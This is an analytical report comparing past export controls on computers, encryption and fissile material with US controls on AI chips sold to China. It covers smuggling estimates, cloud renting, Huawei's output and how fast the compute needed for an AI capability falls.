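The ratings for genetic engineering describe the mid-1970s, when biologists were first agreeing on safety rules. Vermeer notes that the threats and the technology have changed since then.

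Vermeer's conclusion, simplified, is that governments can control physical things but not information. This is roughly right for the extreme cases. Fissile material and the fastest computers have stayed scarce, while face and genomic data quickly became available.

Controls on ordinary computers eroded before controls on encryption, contrary to the simple rule that controls on information erode before controls on physical goods. Encryption methods are pure information, but the export controls applied to companies that needed licences and made the software most people found convenient. Computers were heavy, expensive machines, yet by mid-1995 the lower bound had passed every limit set earlier in the decade.

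The 1991 panel offered a more precise way to tell when a physical product becomes uncontrollable. It called a computer a commodity if it met at least six of these eight conditions:

1. Manufacturers had made at least a million of them worldwide.
2. Each cost less than $25,000.
3. At least two countries outside CoCom produced them.
4. Buyers could get them through several kinds of seller, such as chain stores and resellers.
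5. Another product could do the same job.
6. Each took up less than a cubic metre.
7. Buyers needed no special qualifications.
8. They needed no maintenance, or companies other than the maker could provide it.

All the conditions except size concern the market for the computer, not the machine itself. Personal computers with Intel's 80286 chip easily met the conditions, with well over a million made and some selling for not much more than $1,000. A machine can therefore become nearly as hard to control as a file once enough people have bought one, even if its design doesn't change.

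Vermeer's table supports the same conclusion. Of the four technologies, only nuclear technology had both physical equipment that governments can control and high barriers to development. The internet also depends on controllable equipment, but the barriers to developing it fell. However, the US government deliberately left most decisions about the internet to private organisations, so it isn't an example of failed control.

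Vermeer accepts that governments might not be able to control the relevant hardware if people could create dangerous AI models on general-purpose computers instead of specialised ones.

Control can also work for a while without any scarce object. In the 1970s leading biologists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause, according to an account that Vermeer cites. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the work. The group was small, its members agreed about the danger, and the pause was temporary. A later effort to keep scientists from editing the DNA of human embryos intended for pregnancy had less agreement behind it, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

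### How fissile material stayed under control

Enriched uranium can't be copied like a data file, so a country that wants its own has to build a plant to make it. Physics largely determines how much a bomb needs, so a limit on enriched uranium doesn't go out of date the way a limit on computer speed does.

Governments also offered something in return for restraint. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*). A buyer that breaks the rules can lose fuel, equipment and training. Most of the controls in the six cases gave the people they excluded much less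 reason to cooperate.

Hibbs writes that the IAEA has never concluded that anyone diverted plutonium from an inspected power reactor to make a bomb. Other parts of the system have failed. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Around the same time, a scientist working for Pakistan's programme stole enrichment know-how from a project in the Netherlands. North Korea later left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

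It is harder to tell how much the restrictions on supply explain. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied 21 programmes to develop gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that most countries seeking a bomb now use to enrich uranium, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools became good enough to make centrifuges. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and several of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

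If Kemp is right, the bottleneck on enrichment technology eroded decades ago, and nuclear weapons stayed rare mainly because most governments chose not to build them. He attributes that choice to their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, and to a widespread belief that responsible countries do without nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) also cites American promises to defend allies and sanctions on countries caught trying to get the bomb.

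Kemp's evidence partly undermines fissile material as an example of successful supply control. A country that can build a centrifuge may still be unable to run a whole plant without getting caught. Inspections make political pressure more effective, because governments can't punish a programme they don't know about. A terrorist group presumably still couldn't enrich its own uranium, so guarding existing stocks remains worthwhile even if many countries could make more.

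### Foreign suppliers and allied cooperation

*Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market* (2019) offers another explanation for the small number of nuclear powers. It argues that suppliers that don't form a cartel compete harder as their number grows, and buyers can play them off against one another. China, Russia and the United States try to limit these sales, and they are most likely to succeed when one country dominates the world and least likely when power is spread among several.

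American controls on GPS accuracy, encryption and computers all weakened in the 1990s, even though the United States had no equal then. Political dominance doesn't help much when a country's own exports or radio signal are spreading the product.

When suppliers follow the same rules, buyers can't play them off against each other, which reduces the effective number of suppliers. The main group that coordinates nuclear exports is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members voluntarily agree on guidelines. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, Pakistan and North Korea sold nuclear technology from outside the group, and three members, China, Russia and the United States, have weakened the principle that buyers should accept inspections of all their nuclear activities.

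Even a leaky agreement can have some effect. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, studied sales of missile and weapons technology by Russia, China and North Korea. He found that traditional controls hardly affected this trade, though in some cases they might slow a weapons programme or make it more expensive. Foreign availability therefore depends on price, quality and delay as well as on whether a foreign seller exists.

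Excluded buyers can also put political pressure on an agreement. Many developing countries argue that nuclear export controls violate their right to peaceful technology. China belongs to the suppliers' group but has sponsored UN resolutions that gave these complaints a new forum. Maletta and colleagues report that the General Assembly adopted the resolutions with growing support in 2021, 2022 and 2024.

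Governments have often been bad at recognising foreign availability. The National Academies panel called the American procedure for assessing it "seriously flawed". Officials had no working definition of terms such as "sufficient quantity", so each agency could interpret them to suit its own concerns. They also looked for evidence that a restricted country was already using the foreign product, which meant waiting until the control had failed. The panel wanted them to act earlier, when a product was about to become widely available. The same weakness later affected the computer rules and the limit on images of Israel.

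### How far to trust the comparison

All six cases are here because people eventually got around a control, so the sample is biased. Researchers write more about dramatic failures than about controls that worked. There may be other technologies with a known bypass and a fixed limit whose controls never eroded, but they would not appear in a table of failures. Adding fissile material reduces this bias only slightly, because it is a single case that people remember for controls that lasted.

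Six cases are also too few to test seven features. Suppose three cases eroded quickly and three slowly, and a coin toss decided whether each case had each feature. Each feature would have a 14 in 64 chance of matching the speed of erosion in at least five of the six cases, in one direction or the other. The chance that at least one of the seven would do so is 1 − (50/64)⁷, or about 82 percent, so a feature that looks like a good predictor could easily be a coincidence.

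The features also tend to occur together, so the table can't separate their effects. Things that cost almost nothing to copy usually have many suppliers, and large civilian markets attract companies that develop substitutes. Comparisons within a single case, such as the one between the two GPS signals, are more reliable because fewer other things differ. Supercomputers provide another such comparison, since the same government lost control of the mass-produced machines but kept control of the few that still depended on their makers.

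Signs of failure are also easy to find once the outcome is known, so predictions made beforehand are a better test. Several hold up well. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that a special-purpose machine could break DES, and one did in 1998. The 1991 panel said that the supercomputer threshold was already obsolete and that the number of sites to police would soon rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Four years later, the Stanford study found that computers far above that threshold could not be controlled. However, Seymour Goodman led both the panel and the Stanford study, so they are not independent.

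The panel's forecast for encryption was less accurate. It warned that foreign standards would bypass American interests unless the United States relaxed its export rules. The United States kept strict rules for most of the decade, and five years after the warning American companies still dominated the market for ordinary software. The panel noticed that the methods were spreading but underestimated how long customers would stay with convenient American products.

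Nuclear forecasts, by contrast, tended to overestimate how far weapons would spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s (quoted in Vermeer). Only ten countries have built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) reviewed forecasts since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic.

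A Pentagon memo from earlier in 1963 came closer, predicting eight new nuclear powers for a total of twelve. According to Squassoni and Jennifer Knox's introduction, the memo covered reasons a country might decide against the bomb, including the cost, the lack of a military need and the reaction abroad. Forecasters in these cases were generally better at predicting when people could get a dangerous capability than whether they would want it. NIH's closure fits this pattern, since hardly anyone seems to have wanted to misuse the data.

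## AI chips: scarcity, leakage and rival production

Chinese companies clearly want AI chips, whereas nuclear forecasters misjudged how many governments would want the bomb. The companies have bought smuggled chips, rented others in foreign data centres and ordered more from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, than it can supply. It is harder to establish how much computing power they have obtained, and how much they would have had without the American controls.

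### From design to data centre

An AI chip goes through six steps:

1. A company designs the chip. Nvidia is the largest designer. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs.
2. ASML, the only supplier, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
3. A factory uses those machines to make the processor. For Nvidia's leading chips, that factory belongs to TSMC.
4. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.
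5. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires.
6. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro build the chips into servers, and a cloud company or AI laboratory installs them in a data centre.

Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, which first shipped in 2022. American cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million units sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Nvidia faces real competition from Google, another American company. The research group Epoch AI reports that Google's chip shipments reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

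The computer industry of the 1990s was much less concentrated, with dozens of personal computer makers and fast processors on open sale. A country that wants to make leading AI chips by itself has to replace ASML, TSMC and three memory makers. Each company took decades to get where it is, and replacing one is of limited use without replacing the others.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the chip controls. The table draws mainly on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

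| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | More chips covered | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government says it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
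| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed under licence | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the earlier limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before April 2025. When the US government allowed sales again in July, the Chinese government restricted imports.

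The Diffusion Rule was never properly tested, because the government abandoned it in May 2025 after protests from industry and allies. Companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

The H200 decision had less effect than either side might have expected. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

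### The rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it is, so Chinese companies cannot get around the controls simply by opening a foreign branch. BIS reminded sellers of this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But before the new rule in November, a Chinese company could generally rent chips that somebody else owned. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

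The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. The provision also applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of these places. The data centre can be in any foreign country.

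"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, times the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need about a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

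Splitting the work among several sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites share resources and balance workloads as a unit. The rule also applies if an owner later switches chips from permitted customers to restricted ones. Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

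The rule seems to have affected business immediately. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The paper also points out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

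### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate starts from court cases and press reports alleging that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. The researchers lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They made a separate estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and the size of their orders. Combining the two methods gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents.

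That result depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling gets noticed. Epoch AI's central guess was 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but its range ran from 10 to 80 percent.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company, published a larger estimate in an article on the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. It estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Nanos and colleagues repeat the estimate in *No Red Flags*. Much of the evidence is private, but they published some supporting trade data. China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records shipping to China, because Chinese customs officials record where goods were made and Taiwanese officials record where they went next. The servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia were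 worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is typical of AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar mismatch. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An earlier study by the Washington research institute CNAS (2025) estimated smuggling in 2024 by extrapolating from known cases.

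| Estimate | Period | Amount | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025, through Malaysia only | About $3 billion | – |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | – |

A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws about 25 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million of them. Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI counts these as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Grunewald says they would need over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power up to 2.1 million H100-equivalents.

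This is two to three times Epoch AI's median, but it covers most of an additional year. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At the Super Micro price, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents and bring Epoch AI's total to nearly 1.3 million. The two estimates are therefore compatible, though some of the $11 billion was probably spent on ordinary servers.

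Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible as a description of Nvidia's sales. The smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, made up only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though they made up about a third of China's.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, shows how hard it is to track chips after a sale. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't published the count. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a list of companies subject to special export restrictions.

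### Rented chips and foreign factories

Megaspeed's main business was legal. It installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an October report that Chinese companies would rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The new rule makes the 2027 figure doubtful.

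The first figure is uncertain too, because cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total compute, including rented chips, at about 2.7 million by counting chips and 2.8 million by counting workloads, but its analysts were confident only to within a factor of ten. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the total.

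Renting out chips causes less loss of control than smuggling does, because the owner of a rented chip can still cut off the customer. The November rule therefore has some force even over chips that American companies sold years ago.

Huawei also obtained parts from foreign factories. It bought roughly $500 million of advanced wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* attributes this to TSMC's weak checks of who its customers really were. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

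Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), buying about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, just before the controls took effect. That was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, so it delayed the effect of the controls by more than a year. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for foreign factories to accept orders from Chinese designers, but it can't undo earlier deliveries.

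### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million, and the average Nvidia chip is several times as powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. If the Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much computation per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Some work, such as generating a model's answers, depends more on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip moves data to and from memory.

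Memory also limits Huawei's output. About 750,000 of this year's chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Another 430,000 rely on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 on HBM smuggled this year. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. About a third of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory, and the stockpile is running out. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce around 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028.

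Processor production limits Huawei's output less than memory does. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's best machines, so it prints each layer in several passes with older ones. Its chips have about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's and cost more to make. Even so, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Relieving the memory shortage would therefore increase Huawei's output considerably, though its chips would still be years behind.

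Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips at full speed, whereas Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192. Buyers of restricted supercomputers did the same with clusters in the 1990s, and the approach still has the same weakness. Chips that are far apart share connections, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together.

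That software has caused trouble for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and had to go back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. Running a finished model is easier. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. Training on Chinese chips may be improving. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

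So far, Huawei is not much of an alternative for buyers outside China. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad.

### Measuring a data centre from orbit

Satellite images give an independent check on some of these figures. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied pictures of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted and measured the cooling units on each roof to estimate how much heat the building could remove, and so how much electricity its computers could use. Blurred colours on the fans showed they were turning. The researchers then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside.

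The estimate was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The operating buildings use about 170 megawatts for computing, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The cluster of actual H100s described above uses about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so Huawei needs roughly 70 percent more electricity for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, which makes this less of a handicap than it would be elsewhere.

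Even with seven percent of the largest site's compute, Horinger could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks if the whole site trained one model at 40 percent of its rated speed. Huawei's software probably can't achieve 40 percent, but even half that speed would take less than three months. The controls therefore haven't kept China from training models of the size that American laws target. They limit how many such models Chinese companies can train, how much larger their models can be and how many people can use them.

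### Scoring AI chips against the older cases

The seven factors that a Stanford team devised for supercomputers in 1995 give AI chips a poor score:

| Factor | AI chips in 2026 | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Many buyers can run servers without Nvidia, which inspects some very large orders | Mostly hinders |
| Scalability | Owners can add more servers to a cluster | Hinders |
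| Size | A server is easy to move, but a large cluster fills several buildings | Mixed |
| Number made | Nvidia sells about 5.9 million a year | Hinders |
| Sources of the technology | One maker of the best lithography machines, one leading factory company, three main suppliers of HBM | Helps greatly |
| Distribution channels | Server makers, cloud companies and resellers come between Nvidia and the user | Hinders |
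| Development time | A new generation about every two years | Hinders |

Nvidia sells more units in a few hours than the computer makers of 1995 thought they could track. By the Stanford test, nobody can control individual AI chips, and the smuggling figures support this conclusion.

But the one factor in favour of control is unusually strong. Governments that can't follow a chip after its sale can still limit how many chips a rival can make. The 1990s controls couldn't do this, because anyone could buy the parts for a fast computer. Quantity also matters more now. A weapons designer could meet most of their needs with one smuggled workstation, but a single AI server is useless for training a leading model.

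The features that went with erosion in the earlier cases also give a divided result:

| Feature | AI chips | Most similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly free to copy? | No | Fissile material |
| Produced by ordinary civilian activity? | No | Satellite images |
| Independent suppliers | Few | Fastest supercomputers |
| Civilian demand | Huge, for the same chips | Ordinary computers |
| Substitute | Rented chips, and Huawei's in limited numbers | Satellite images |
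| Withheld or degraded? | Best chips withheld, weaker ones sold at times | Encryption |
| Fixed limit? | Yes, often revised | Supercomputers |
| Years to erosion | About 2 for small orders, none yet for the largest clusters | Supercomputers |

The clearest warning sign was a known bypass, renting chips through the cloud. The government took four years to restrict it, although people were proposing checks on cloud customers soon after the first controls in 2022. As with supercomputers, the most likely outcome is that small quantities of chips stay easy to get while the largest systems stay scarce. How long that lasts depends mainly on Chinese memory and lithography. Epoch AI found that if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, which it considers optimistic, Huawei would then make at most 18 percent as much compute as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Epoch AI doesn't expect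 China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

### Do the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that selling it American chips would keep it dependent on them. This argument has some merit. India built its Param computers after the United States restricted its access to a Cray supercomputer, and a shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese engineers a reason to improve Huawei's software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

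Supporters of the controls reply that China can't yet replace the chips it can't buy. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. China also seems unlikely to accept dependence on American chips. Its government restricted H20 imports just after Washington allowed them, which suggests that it wants its own industry whatever the United States sells.

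Huawei's rapid growth is only partly evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency in AI chips. In 2024 China legally received about a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, while Huawei made only 200,000. Huawei's output has since grown more than sevenfold, while access to Nvidia's chips has become less reliable. But much of that growth used Taiwanese processors and Korean memory.

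Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) modelled two American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies can rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the government stops smuggling, renting and H200 sales. The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have in 2030 as Chinese companies could use:

| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
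|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter policy | 17 | 5 |

If Huang is entirely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and loose ones keep it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. In 2027, it would be about twelvefold under strict controls and sevenfold under loose ones. On these figures, strict controls would not reduce the American lead before 2030.

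The case for selling is therefore stronger over a longer period. If China made its own lithography machines and memory, American chip controls could never restrict it again, and the period the model covers ends before that could happen. Rhodium's strict scenario also assumes that the US government can shut down smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has failed to do in four years. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is something between the two policies, in which China keeps building its own industry and the United States doesn't fully enforce its controls.

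## How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Rhodium's forecasts compare how much compute the United States and China will have. But the amount of compute needed for a given capability also falls every year, because developers find more efficient methods. This is called algorithmic progress. If a new method lets a developer use 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the performance that used to take 3 × 10²⁵, researchers would say that the developer's "effective compute" has tripled, even though the chips are the same.

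A fixed limit on compute therefore permits more capability each year. Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls include a factor of 3 a year and a factor of 60 a year. At the first rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, California's threshold, will need only 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years. At the second rate, the same fall takes about seven months.

### How researchers measure it

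The simplest way to measure this decline is to pick an old model and find how little compute a newer method needs to match it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the most efficient method needed 44 times less compute, or about 1.7 times less each year.

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law to them, in which a model's error at predicting text is roughly

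*A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The team then let *N* and *D* count for more each year, so that one parameter in 2023 was equivalent to several in 2012, and estimated the rates that best fitted the data. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so if better methods let a developer halve both, compute falls by three-quarters. In the best fit, the compute needed halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year.

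Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used newer models and simpler mathematics. Scher tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gave 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

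The higher figure depends heavily on a single score. At 45 points, the compute needed appeared to fall by a factor of about 30,000 a year, because Grok 3 reached that score first with an enormous amount of compute and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Methods can't have improved that much in a week. Leaving out the 45-point level reduces the weighted average from 57 to about 25. After considering other evidence, Scher's best guess was 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

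Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 paper, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he guessed a factor of 10 a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review written for governments, gives 2 to 6.

Researchers who train old and new designs side by side get lower estimates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small language models and extrapolated to larger ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets.

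| Source | What it covers | Method | Fall in compute needs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Matching an old model | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | First stage of language model training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Same stage, 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Same stage, 2019–2025 | Small experiments | 1.6 times |
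| Scher | Matching existing models, 2023–2025 | Least compute at each score | 16 to 57 times |
| Anson Ho | All training | Judgement | 10 times |
| International AI Safety Report | AI training | Review of research | 2 to 6 times |

### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly later developers match a capability that others have already reached. Later developers know the capability is possible, can copy published methods, and may also train on the leading model's outputs (distillation). Other researchers want to know how much new methods improve the leading models themselves. This is harder to observe because it requires estimating how well the old methods would have done with today's compute.

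For a control meant to stop an existing capability from spreading, the relevant measure is catch-up, so a factor of 3 is probably too low. A commenter who called Scher's method unreliable still agreed, and expected the compute needed for one score to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

The lower estimates also leave out much of modern training. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, the initial stage when a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Anson Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. However, these models use more compute for each answer, which offsets part of the saving in training.

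Benchmarks can exaggerate progress because developers tune new models to do well on them, which they couldn't have done for models built before the benchmarks existed.

Better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han found that improved datasets cut compute needs 12-fold over six years, while improved model designs cut them 3.7-fold. Millidge (2025) had argued much the same a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but noted signs that new methods were beginning to matter more. Patel and Han's experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and they think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text as well.

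The gains also overlap. Separate gains of 12 and 3.7 times multiply to 44, but the newest design and dataset together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found a combined gain of 7.9 from separate gains that multiplied to 21.7. Multiplying the savings reported in individual papers will therefore overestimate the total.

The statistical estimates are fragile too. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Anson Ho now calls "clearly false". The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made progress look as much as nine times too fast. Ho and colleagues' original range was equivalent to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, and a recalculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5 and 64. The agreement among several estimates near 3 or 4 is less reassuring than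 it looks, because one of them measures the cost of running models, not training them, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The compute needed to catch up with recent models seems more likely to fall by a factor of 10 to 20 a year than by a factor of 3 or 60, but the evidence is too weak to rule out any of these figures.

### How long a gap lasts

Suppose a capability needs *F* times the compute that an unmonitored group can muster. Each year the need falls by a factor *g*, and the group's own compute grows by a factor *u*. After *t* years the gap is *F* ÷ (*g* × *u*)ᵗ. The gap closes when this reaches 1, which happens after

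*t* = ln *F* ÷ ln(*g* × *u*) years.

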